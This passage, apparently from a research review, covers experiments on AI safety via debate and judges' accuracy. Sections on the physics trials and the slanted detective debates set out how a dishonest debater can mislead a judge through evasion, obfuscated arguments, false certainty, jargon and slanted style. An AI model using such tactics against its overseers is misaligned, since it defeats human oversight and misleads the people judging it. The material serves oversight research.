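The puzzles also leave out deliberate deception. The wrong arguments were honest mistakes, and most contained the same simple oversight rather than an error deliberately hidden in a long proof. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* suggests that group discussion works best when people disagree but have a common incentive. The students had one because they all wanted the right answer, but a dishonest AI debater tries to get the judge to choose the wrong one. The complete failure of false arguments in the table therefore probably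 reflects the most favorable conditions for truth.

### Debaters who argue an assigned side

University debating competitions come closer to that situation, because the organisers assign sides at random and debaters may have to defend views they don't hold. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions, covering 19 motions. The debaters learned their motion and side, prepared for 15 minutes without looking anything up, then debated for about an hour.

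Before and after each debate, Schwardmann and colleagues asked the debaters how likely certain factual statements were to be true. Each statement would help one side if it were true. For a motion regretting free movement within the European Union, one statement was that more than 35% of Britons in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. Accurate answers raised a debater's chance of winning a cash prize.

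At the start of the competition, debaters who would later argue for and against a motion had the same beliefs about the facts. After 15 minutes of preparation, their beliefs differed by about seven percentage points, with each group leaning towards the facts that suited its side. Sides were assigned at random, so the assignment gave them no evidence about what was true. After an hour of debate, the gap was about five points. The change was small enough to be due to chance, although the study could easily have missed a modest convergence. Most of the gap remained the next day.

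The debaters had listened to the other side, as the average number of opposing arguments they could name rose from 2.8 to 3.5 in the two online competitions. Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros had no clear effect on the gap in factual beliefs. The gap was smaller among the more experienced debaters, at about four points compared with about ten among the rest.

Disagreement along political lines did shrink. Before the debates, people whose politics matched the motion gave answers about 4.6 points more favourable to it than other people did. Afterwards the difference was 1.4 points. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that the debate kept reinforcing each person's assigned side but not their politics, since many were arguing against their own political views. If they are right, hearing both sides can bring people closer on the facts when they aren't defending a position, which is encouraging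 for the use of human judges.

The adjudicators in the online competitions, who had no side to defend, answered the same factual questions as the debaters. On average, their answers gave them a 69% chance of winning the prize, compared with about 65% for the debaters. They answered before the debate, so the difference shows the benefit of having no side rather than of listening to the arguments.

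These results also make sincerity a poor sign of truth, because fifteen minutes of preparation was enough to make people believe somewhat more in whichever side they had drawn. Debaters who already agreed with their assigned side scored slightly higher, although the evidence for this is weak. If judges do reward conviction, they will reward it equally in debaters who are sincerely wrong.

### AI persuasion without an opponent

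When an AI system argues alone, listeners have to check its claims themselves. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 people in the UK discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. The researchers measured how far people's opinions moved and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

Extra training for persuasion made AI models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions did so by up to 27%. The methods that worked best led the models to include more information in the conversation, but also made their claims less accurate.

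The number of claims may cause both the persuasion and the errors, because a model that has to produce many claims may run out of well-supported ones and start adding doubtful ones. So this finding doesn't show that a false claim persuades better than a true one. But the errors did not stop the more persuasive models from winning people over. If listeners had noticed most of the false claims and held them against the model, accuracy and persuasiveness should have risen together.

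The same group's 2026 experiments linked AI's advantage over human experts to its speed, which also makes its claims harder to check. Someone who could look up any one of 20 claims is unlikely to look up all of them during a conversation, and has to take most on trust.

### When the judge can check

Truth seems to have a large advantage when listeners can check a claim for themselves, and little or none when they have to trust the speaker. This evidence comes from comparing quite different experiments, so other differences could explain the result. The puzzles were short and nobody was trying to deceive, while the lie-detection studies mostly used personal stories that a stranger could not verify. A proper test would give two groups of judges the same debate and let only one group check the disputed facts.

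If the pattern holds, the accuracy of an AI debate's judge will depend heavily on whether the argument reaches a claim the judge can check. Irving and colleagues' dispute about primes does, because it ends at a single number, but a dispute about why young people volunteer may never do so. The judge would then have to decide whom to trust, and people make such decisions correctly only slightly more often than chance.

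An opponent could still make a difference, because claims are easier to check when the reader knows where to look. A reader who would never find the one false claim among 20 may be able to confirm in a minute that it is false once the other debater has pointed to it. The people in the one-sided AI conversations had nobody to do this for them. Experiments in which people judge AI debates with known answers would be needed to test whether it helps enough in practice.

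## How often human judges of AI debates find the right answer

Most experiments on whether debate helps people find the truth use a reading-comprehension test. Two debaters can read a story that the judge cannot. The judge sees a question about the story with one right and one wrong answer, reads the debaters' arguments, and picks an answer. This test is a stand-in for questions that only a superhuman AI can answer, as Michael (2024) explains in *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Nobody could check a judge's verdicts on those questions, so researchers choose a judge who knows less than the debaters about something other people know, and measure how close debate brings that judge to an expert's accuracy.

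The questions come from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The stories are fiction, so judges can't know the answers from elsewhere. The later experiments used only hard questions, those that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but careful readers got right. Researchers compare judges' accuracy in debate with accuracy in consultancy, with unaided guessing, or with the accuracy of people who have read the story.

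The experiments that established this method date from 2020 to 2024. People played the debaters in the earliest ones, and the AI debaters in later ones were far weaker than current models.

### Trials with physics questions

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes the first sustained trials, in which people debated tricky physics problems, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. The judges could read the whole problem but found the physics confusing, while the debaters had studied it. The team wanted rules under which judges would pick the honest debater more than 90% of the time, whatever the dishonest one tried. Its debaters therefore looked for dishonest ways to win, and the team changed the rules when they found one. The team was not trying to estimate how often judges are right.

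| Problem | What a dishonest debater could do | Rule added |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Avoid precise answers and steer the debate away from weak points | Each round narrows to one disputed claim, and the last round decides the debate |
| Misleading implication | Make claims that are each true but together suggest something false | Debaters can also dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Ambiguity | Change what a word means when challenged | Cross-examination |
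| Looping | Return to the same question so that the debate never reaches a point the judge can check | Choosing where the debate goes next costs points |
| False certainty | Claim to be 99.99% sure when 98% is justified, and look better 98% of the time | A scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities |

In the debates about ice, "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice with the air trapped in it. A dishonest debater could use one meaning to defend a premise and the other to draw a conclusion, and the honest debater had too little space to explain the difference. Cross-examination lets the honest debater question a copy of the opponent, saved when the opponent made the statement in question. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument has since come under attack, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. People can't copy themselves, so human debaters could only approximate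 this rule.

Barnes and Christiano found no rule that dealt with what they call obfuscated arguments. In Irving and colleagues' example about prime numbers, the honest debater always knows which half of the range contains the false count. But a dishonest debater can build a long argument out of plausible steps without knowing which are false. The honest debater then knows that the conclusion is wrong but not where the mistake is. If one step in 1,000 is false and the judge has time to check ten at random, the judge will find it 1% of the time. The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be as long. Barnes and Christiano could construct such arguments for every physics question they had been studying.

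People trying to break a set of rules are good at finding its weaknesses, but their successes do not show how often judges would go wrong in ordinary use. The trials produced no accuracy figure to compare with the later ones. They do show that an honest expert can lose to a dishonest one when the judge can see the whole question and doesn't understand the subject.

### Short debates about a text the judge can open

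Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) introduced the stories and used many more judges in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three short excerpts from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large if the answer was wrong. The 194 judges worked online and earned 15 cents per question, plus 40 cents if they were right. They had 90 seconds, during which they could also look at the story.

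Judges who had only the story were right between 63% and 70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Adding the excerpts chosen by both writers raised accuracy to between 72% and 74%. The writers' arguments did not help further, as accuracy was between 68% and 72% when judges had those too. In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of the judges said they had come to distrust the arguments and ignored them. Judges also slightly favoured whichever answer had the longer argument, although the arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long.

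The two writers in that experiment never replied to each other, so neither could point out the other's mistakes. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a written reply to each argument. One question was about the main concern of an alien ship. The right answer was to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was to deliver them to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer argued that the masters were probably bounty hunters, because bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed.

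This time the researchers kept the better half of 32 judges and allowed up to five minutes per judgment. After reading the arguments and replies, judges were right 72% of the time and wrong 21%, and they abstained in the rest. With only the story and the excerpts, they were right 75% of the time and wrong 17%. When the researchers changed the rewards so that judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, judges gave 4.9 right answers for every wrong one, whether or not they had read the arguments and replies. None of these differences was statistically significant.

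Parrish and colleagues rated a sample of the arguments above seven out of ten on average, so the arguments were not obviously bad. But a judge who can open the story depends less on the debaters than a supervisor of a much more knowledgeable AI would. Both experiments tested whether arguments help readers beyond what they can find by searching the story themselves, and on these questions the arguments did not help.

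### Debates about a hidden text

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) did not let the judge read the story. The 19 participants, who included 12 members of New York University's debate team and six of the researchers, took turns as debaters and judges. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters quoted from the story. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so the judge knew they were word for word. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue, and could also comment or ask questions.

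The scoring encouraged judges to report how sure they really were. A judge who gave the right answer a probability of *p* scored log₂ *p*, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Before that penalty, a judge who said 50% scored −1. One who said 90% scored −0.15 if right and −3.3 if wrong.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, although debates were about a third shorter. The researchers estimated that nobody could do better than about 92.5%, because some questions were flawed. Debaters quoted only 3.5% of the story on average, so judges saw little of it.

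The ten-point advantage of debate has a margin of error of about ten points either way (p = 0.04). The comparison was also not fully controlled, because the researchers started the debates in February 2023 but developed consultancy only in June, and the group of participants changed in between. Still, debate probably did better because an opponent can supply key evidence that the judge might not get from a dishonest consultant. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, and in about half of the mistaken consultancies the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

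The judges' confidence was less impressive than their accuracy. In consultancies they scored −1.24 on average, worse than if they had stopped at once and said 50%. In debates they scored −0.89, only slightly better than if they had done so. When they were at least 95% sure of a verdict in a debate, they were right 88% of the time. Anyone using these verdicts to train an AI, or to decide whether to trust one, would need to discount the judges' certainty.

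Michael and colleagues also looked for the causes of the roughly two dozen wrong verdicts in debates. In 46% of them, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could answer the opening statements. The researchers blamed rhetoric and style in only 8%, or about two debates. That is a much smaller role than one might expect from the recordings of public debates. But the researchers knew which verdicts were wrong when they assigned the causes, and style may sway a judge without showing in the transcript.

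The same test with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters showed no benefit from debate. Judges were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancies. GPT-4 quoted the story less than half as much as people did and often repeated itself. It was also unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time when it did so alone, which left little room for an opponent to improve their accuracy.

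The AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) were much more effective. The researchers had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument, and another model chose the one most likely to persuade a judge. Debates ran for three rounds of up to 150 words per debater, and the software marked each quotation as verified or unverified. The researchers trained 30 human judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. Selecting judges for accuracy would have required known answers, which debate is supposed to do without.

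Unaided judges, who saw only the question and the two answers, were right 60% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so the judges could sometimes tell the right answer from the wording. Consultancy raised accuracy to 78%, and debate raised it to 88%. In an earlier study, people who could read the stories got 89% on a broader set of hard questions. The judges of debates came close to that, but readers would probably do better than 89% on the clearer questions used here.

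Judges' confidence predicted their accuracy better than it had in the previous experiment. In debates where the judge asked no questions, discarding every verdict with less than 75% confidence raised accuracy to 94% and kept 65% of the debated questions. The most common cause of the remaining errors in debates was again a weak case from the honest side, usually because it chose poor quotations.

Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters made AI judges' verdicts more accurate, but they did not establish this for human judges. In consultancy, more persuasive models made the verdicts less accurate. As debaters got better at winning, they improved more when arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one. This is the pattern Irving and colleagues hoped for when they claimed that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Stronger debaters may simply be better at finding the passage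 that settles the question, which helps the side that has one. But developers had already trained these models to be honest assistants, and Khan and colleagues caution that debate may work less well with deceptive models.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Debaters | Judge's access to the story | Accuracy in debate | Accuracy in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | People | 90 seconds | 68–72% | 72–74% with story and excerpts |
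| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | People | Up to 5 minutes | 72% | 75% with story and excerpts |
| Michael and colleagues | People | Quotations only | 84% | 74% in consultancy |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Quotations only | 78% | 80% in consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Quotations only | 88% | 78% in consultancy, 60% unaided |

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with a judge who had the story and the best excerpts from both sides. The later experiments compared it with a judge who had neither, or who heard from only one debater. Debate can easily help the second kind of judge without helping the first. Neither of the later teams tested human judges who saw both sides' quotations without the arguments, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the arguments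 rather than the quotations. The first experiment by Parrish and colleagues suggests that the quotations may account for much of it.

Verified quotations matter more when the judge cannot read the story. Without them, as Khan and colleagues point out, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer was right. But a quotation can only prove that something is in the story, not that something is missing. In the debate about the alien ship, the honest writer's best point was that the story never mentions bounty hunters. A reader with the story open can check that, but a judge who sees only quotations has to infer it from the opponent's failure to quote a passage about them. The honest debater in the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits had a similar problem, because it could not show the judge a blank spot.

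Length is a less likely explanation. The first debates were very short, but so were Khan and colleagues', at no more than 900 words. AI judges in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* were equally accurate after one turn and two. People may need a second round more than those models did, since a quarter of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' debates came from judges who stopped after one round. But Parrish and colleagues' judges gained nothing from the replies, so more rounds are not enough on their own.

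The judge's freedom to ask questions does not seem to explain the difference either. Khan and colleagues ran debates with and without questions from the judge, and accuracy was identical. This surprised them, because a judge can use questions to direct the debaters to whatever is still unclear. Perhaps the judges had little to clear up, since they could follow the story and only lacked facts about it. Questions might be more useful where a judge has misunderstood the problem, as in Irving and Askell's informal trial.

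The debaters' skill probably matters. Both teams used versions of GPT-4 under similar rules, but only Khan and colleagues generated many arguments and selected the most persuasive. Their debaters gave the judge a stronger case for the right answer, and their consultants were harder to catch lying, so debate could help the judge more.

### Missing information and missing ability

Judges in these experiments could have answered nearly every question if the researchers had let them read the story. But a person who supervises a more capable AI may have all the information and still be unable to follow the reasoning. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, hiding information leaves the judge's reasoning abilities intact, and the main difficulty in this research is imitating the gap in capability between people and superhuman AI.

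The best direct test of this objection before 2025 used AI judges. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had a strong model debate on nine sets of questions, with weaker models as judges. On three sets, the debaters had read an article that the judge could not see. Debate made the judge more accurate on these sets than answering unaided, but no more accurate than when it could read the article. On the other six sets, which included mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, and debate helped slightly or not at all.

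These results support the objection, but they don't settle it for human judges. Kenton and colleagues suspect that developers train models mainly to answer questions directly, which would make judging a debate an unfamiliar task for them. People, by contrast, have experience weighing two sides of an argument. The physics trials are some evidence that people struggle too, since dishonest debaters still found ways to win even though the judges could see the whole problem. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in a more recent experiment without a hidden text. That gain still left them far below the 88% in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

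The hidden-text test is still relevant to some kinds of oversight. A supervisor with an hour to spare can't read most of a large program, or most of the records of what an AI agent did in a week, even if each line is easy to understand. Two debaters could quote the few lines that matter, as the debaters did with the stories. But we can learn little from these experiments about debates over a new proof or a drug design, where the judge could read the decisive passage and still be unable to evaluate it.

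Consultancy is also an easy standard to beat, because the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time by design. If a real AI system chose its own answer and were right 90% of the time, a judge who always agreed with it would also be right 90% of the time, without any debate. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) found that people who were told a model was usually right gained no overall advantage from reading its arguments for both answers. The arguments did help when the model was wrong, which is when oversight matters most.

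An average can also hide questions on which most judges are wrong. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges' accuracy ranged from 72% on one story to 29% on another.

### How these judges differ from a public audience

An audience at a public debate gains nothing by being right, but Parrish and colleagues paid their judges for each correct answer. Michael and colleagues paid theirs by the hour but ranked them on a leaderboard, so both groups had a reason to look for the truth. Michael and colleagues also showed their judges the correct answer after each debate, which gave them a chance to learn from their mistakes.

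The judges also had little reason to prefer either answer. They were asked questions such as what an alien ship wants, which have no bearing on anyone's politics. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' sessions, the judge began between 45% and 55% sure of an answer. By contrast, most of the audience at Project Debater's debate on preschool subsidies already agreed with the motion, and many of them may have been thinking of their children, taxes or political party. Michael and colleagues say they did not test how debate works on judges with strong opinions.

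The judges could also be certain that a highlighted quotation was genuine, whereas the audience at the debate on millennials could not check what share of millennials had volunteered. This may explain much of the gap between these experiments and the research on lie detection. On Bond and DePaulo's data, judges who chose between two speakers by their manner would be right about 57% of the time. Judges of human debates, in which speakers could quote the story and faced an opponent, were right 84% of the time. They still had to interpret the quotations, but they did not have to decide whom to believe about what the story said.

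## An experiment that gave one AI debater a rhetorical advantage

The recordings of public debates could not show the effect of a side's style separately from that of its arguments. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues came closer to separating them in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They had language models write debates about detective stories, then gave one side's speeches a slant, a style of arguing that might exploit a bias in the judge. The slanted side won 59% of the verdicts. It would have won about half if style made no difference, because the honest debater had the slant about as often as the dishonest one.

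### Debates about four detective stories

The stories are short puzzles with known solutions, about a missing quarterback, a missing diamond necklace, a missing briefcase and a missing school trophy. In each debate, the honest debater accused the real culprit, while the dishonest debater accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the original puzzle had found most suspicious. In the necklace story, for example, a rich woman forgets her necklace on a bed as guests arrive for a party. The culprit is Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels leave dents in thick carpet, and the innocent suspect is Colonel Barrow, whose baggy suit has large pockets.

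Both debaters knew the whole story and had to keep to its facts, so the dishonest one could mislead only by how it chose and interpreted evidence. The judges saw only the debate. Each debater spoke three times, first setting out facts that favoured its side, then making its accusation, and finally answering the other side's accusation. The debates were roughly 600 to 800 words long.

Liu and colleagues produced one plain debate per story and 16 versions in which one debater had one of four kinds of slant. The anchoring slant treated one early point as the standard for judging everything later. The fallacy slant used faulty reasoning, such as pretending that only two explanations were possible. The jargon slant put ordinary facts into legal or technical language, and the length slant made the speeches longer. Every story had each kind of slant on both sides, for a total of 68 debates.

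The researchers recruited 400 people online to judge one debate each, and paid them $4.50, plus 50 cents for picking the real culprit. They excluded 31 people, mostly for reading implausibly fast. That left 369 people, of whom 72 had read a plain debate and 297 a slanted one.

### How far the slants moved the verdicts

The first speaker was chosen by 66.9% of judges when that speaker had the slant, and by 49.7% when the second speaker had it. Half of that gap, 8.6 percentage points, is the average shift towards the side with the slant (95% interval: 2.9 to 14.2 points). The interval may be somewhat too narrow because it treats the judges as independent, although about five people read each slanted version and all the versions came from four stories.

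| Slant | Shift towards the slanted side (points) | 95% interval | Judges who identified the slanted side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | 32% |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | 24% |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | 28% |
| Length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | 35% |
| **All four** | **8.6** | **2.9 to 14.2** | **30%** |

None of the four estimates is statistically significant on its own, because only about 75 people judged each kind of slant. Detecting a shift of 8.6 points reliably would take around 250 judges for each. The estimates are also too close together to show that one slant works better than another.

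Besides lengthening the speeches, the length slant added a second reason for the accusation, with its own facts. A judge who gives that reason some weight isn't necessarily making a mistake, so the 11.1-point estimate mixes the effect of length with the effect of evidence. The other three slants average about eight points, so the overall result does not depend on the length slant.

Overall, judges picked the real culprit in 190 of 369 debates (51.5%). They did no better in the plain debates, where they were right in 37 of 72 (51.4%). The slants left average accuracy unchanged because they helped the honest and dishonest debaters equally often. But the published totals imply that judges were right about 60% of the time when the honest debater had the slant and only about 43% when the dishonest one did, so they would have done worse than chance if only dishonest debaters had used slants.

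Accuracy in the plain debates was far below the 88% in Khan and colleagues' debates about stories hidden from the judges. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues gave both debaters the same outline, with the same number of reasons in the same order, and did not let them introduce new evidence in their final speeches. The judges also had no verified quotations and couldn't ask questions. A small advantage in style can decide the verdict when two cases look equally strong.

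The same slant would probably matter less in a more informative debate. In the researchers' statistical model, a slant multiplied the odds that a judge would choose the side it favored by 1.44. If the odds start out even, that side's chance of being chosen rises from 50% to 59%. Judges who are right 88% of the time have odds of about 7.3 to 1 of choosing correctly. An equally strong slant toward the dishonest side would reduce those odds to 5.1 to 1 and accuracy to about 84%, a change about half as large as the 9-point rise from even odds.

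In the plain debates, 70.8% of judges chose the first speaker, more than when the first speaker had a slant. Compared with a plain debate, a slant seemed to help only the second speaker, which complicates the main result. This may be chance, because with just 72 judges the 70.8% has a margin of error of about ten points. The 8.6-point figure mainly reflects the difference between giving the slant to one speaker and giving it to the other.

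A shift of this size could also decide a close public debate. But style probably has less influence on people who arrive with an opinion than on judges who had never heard of the necklace.

### Whether judges noticed

After giving their verdicts, the judges answered questions about bias in the debate. Among those who had read a slanted debate, 55% said they had noticed biased arguing, but so did 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 88 of the 297 (30%) correctly named the slanted side, and 33 (11%) named the kind of slant. Those 88 chose the slanted side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

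Liu and colleagues suggest that people who recognise a slant may discount the argument. Another explanation is possible because people gave their verdict before they were asked about bias. Someone who has just decided that Colonel Barrow is innocent may be inclined to call the debater who accused him biased. If that debater had the slant, the researchers would count this person as having spotted it. Some of the 88 must also have guessed. If all 164 people who reported bias had picked a side at random, about 82 would have been right.

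Judges who named the slanted side were not noticeably more accurate either. They identified the culprit 52% of the time, compared with 51% for the other judges. Researchers could test whether awareness protects judges by warning a random half of them about slants before the debate.

Experience and confidence did not protect judges from the slant. Judges who said they were familiar with the slant in their debate chose the slanted side as often as others did. Those most familiar with detective stories were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for the least familiar, though this difference is close to what chance could produce. Judges who rated their confidence at six or seven out of seven were right less than half the time. Discarding the least confident verdicts, as Khan and colleagues did, would therefore not have helped.

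The judges' explanations offer a weak but more hopeful sign. Of the 242 explanations the researchers analysed, 56 relied mainly on physical evidence, and 77% of those judges were right, compared with 46% of the others. Most of this difference comes from the necklace story, in which the dents in the carpet were the important clue. In that story, 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with four of the other 16. In the quarterback story, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges towards evidence, perhaps with checklists, but physical evidence helps only if it points to the culprit. Judges who relied on it still chose the slanted side 69% of the time.

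### Speaking first and speaking last

Speaking order made the largest difference in the experiment. Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest debater spoke first and 41% when the honest debater spoke second. In the plain debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. According to the researchers' test, such a gap would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand.

That test is misleading because the order never changed within a story. The honest debater always spoke first in the quarterback and necklace stories, and always second in the briefcase and trophy stories. Comparing 63% with 41% therefore means comparing one pair of stories with the other. With only two stories in each pair, differences between the stories are unlikely to average out, though Liu and colleagues argue that they avoided this problem by having the honest debater open in half of the stories.

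Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% for the quarterback story, 66% for the necklace, 51% for the trophy and 29% for the briefcase. If speaking order had no effect and some stories were just harder to judge, the honest debater would still speak first in the two easiest stories one time in six, because there are six ways to choose two stories from four. A one-in-six chance is much weaker evidence of an order effect than a one-in-a-thousand chance.

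Votes from the puzzle website give some evidence that the effect is real. Of readers' guilty votes for the two suspects, the real culprit received 84% in the quarterback story, 53% in the necklace, 58% in the briefcase and 86% in the trophy. The two pairs of stories were about equally hard for people who read them in full, averaging 68% and 72%, but debate judges did much worse on the second pair, the briefcase and the trophy. Speaking order could be the reason, especially since the first speaker introduced the case to people who knew nothing about it. But the debates may also have left out clues that helped readers solve those two puzzles.

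Miller and Campbell's results would predict no order effect here. Liu and colleagues could have tested this by reversing the order of the speeches in half of the debates about each story. This would have needed little rewriting, because the debaters never saw each other's wording. *When Order Matters* (2026) describes a comparison like this, running the same AI models on the same questions in mirrored orders. It studies groups of AI agents that influence one another's answers, and reports a bias towards the first speaker.

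AI judges often seem to favour the last speaker instead. On the four plain detective debates, six AI models chose the second speaker in 15 of 24 verdicts, although most people chose the first. Older models showed this preference more strongly. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 favoured the side that spoke last. In *Debatrix* (2024), GPT-4 judged competition debates in which two teams spoke in the first half and two in the second. It always chose a team from the second half, usually the one that spoke last.

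*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, which used 145 questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. Four AI models debated one another in pairs before an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The second debater could read the first one's latest statement before writing its own, and it also spoke last. Each pair met 290 times, so the second debater would win about 145 debates if order made no difference. The second debater won significantly more than that in five of the six pairings.

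Carro and colleagues attribute the judge's preference for the second debater to bias, but that debater may have argued better because it had more to respond to. The questions had no right answers, so we can't tell whether the judge was wrong to prefer its arguments.

The way the debaters got their sides could also have produced the result. The first debater chose its side after reading a description of a judge whose views conflicted with its own, and the models often picked the side that would please this imaginary judge. The real judge did not hold those views. On average, it gave the same answer in 86% of the debates on a question, regardless of who was arguing. If the real judge agreed with the models' original opinions, the first debater would often have chosen the losing side.

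In their 2026 experiment with human judges, Carro and colleagues avoided the effects of speaking order by having both debaters write at the same time. The evidence doesn't yet show whether human judges favour the first speaker or the last. If people favour the first and AI judges favour the last, researchers can't use AI judges to work out which order is fair when people judge.

### How the design may have affected the size of the shift

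Before showing the slanted debates to people, Liu and colleagues tested each one on six AI models. They kept a debate only if the slant moved at least one model toward the side it favored and moved none away from it. Otherwise, they generated a new version. This selection probably makes the 8.6 points larger than the effect of a typical slanted speech. How much larger depends on whether the arguments that sway AI models also sway people.

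This kind of selection can have a strong effect. On the same measure, the slants moved the AI models' own verdicts by about 25 points, three times as much as they moved people's. That figure is bound to be high, because the researchers chose the debates for their effect on those same models. The human judges played no part in the selection, so their result isn't exaggerated in this way.

Selection may be less of a flaw if the question is what a trained debater could do, because training also selects winning arguments, with far more attempts and with feedback from the judges themselves. The debaters in this experiment only followed instructions to argue in a certain style and did not adapt it to the reader, so 8.6 points could be an underestimate for a system trained to win.

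The estimate of the slant's effect is probably too high because the opponent couldn't respond to the slant. When the researchers added a slant to one debater's speeches, they left the opponent's speeches unchanged from the plain debate. The opponent replied to a fixed summary of the accusation and never saw the slanted wording, so it couldn't point out that a technical term added nothing or that there was a third explanation.

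The opponent might be able to respond without making the debate much longer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested AI judges on code and logic problems and found that removing the rebuttal rounds made no measurable difference. A single independent critique provided most of the benefit. But that critique could address the answer's actual flaws, and the judge had to check its claims rather than summarise them. Liu and colleagues could test the effect of a response by letting the opponent read the slanted speech before writing its reply, then showing the old and new versions to different judges.

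Only one debater had a slant in each debate, which also makes its effect easier to see. If both debaters learned the same style, their advantages might cancel out, but they might not if the style suits false claims better than true ones. Jargon, for instance, could help a debater hide a weak argument but do little for one whose evidence is clear. The experiment was too small to compare the slants in this way, and it included no debates where both sides had a slant.

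## Judges' prior beliefs and panels of judges

The judges of the detective debates had no opinion about the missing necklace before they started reading, but a real supervisor will often already have a view, as most of the audience at a public debate does. Three teams have recorded judges' answers before and after the judges heard from an AI, and compared both answers with the truth. Like a transition table, their results show changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong separately, which a net vote swing does not.

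### Mainstream and sceptical judges on COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose claims about COVID-19 because many people hold strong, opposing views on it. From 650 survey respondents, they selected 34 with mainstream scientific views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. The judges decided whether claims were true or false, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones, or that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps patients in hospital.

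The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o. They argued for three rounds, and the judges could ask questions in each. The models could cite both reliable and unreliable sources, but the judges could not open them. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Protocol | Right before | Right after | Went from wrong to right | Went from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
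| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 15.5% | 8.6% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | 19.9% | 14.9% |

Debate ended 15.2 points ahead of consultancy for mainstream judges and only 4.7 points ahead for sceptics, though the 4.7-point lead could be due to chance. Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points. The leads differed because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate, but this difference in how the groups responded to consultancy could also be due to chance (p = 0.13).

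Among mainstream judges, debate and consultancy corrected almost exactly the same share of wrong answers. Debate did better because fewer judges abandoned a correct answer. Across both groups, judges who started with the right answer switched about half the time when a consultant argued for the wrong one.

The sceptics started out almost as accurate as the mainstream judges, so their general views had little effect on how they answered these particular claims. Comparing the two groups is therefore a weak test of whether a false belief prevents correction. The judges' initial confidence is more informative. Debate corrected 62% of the wrong answers that judges had given with low confidence, 50% with moderate confidence and 33% with high confidence. Consultancy corrected 42% of the high-confidence errors, although that difference could be chance too.

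Rahman and colleagues also measured how well judges' confidence matched their accuracy, using the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the outcome (1 if the judge was right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates, only slightly better than always saying 50%, and 0.335 after consultancies, which is worse. Michael and colleagues' judges showed the same pattern with a different scoring rule.

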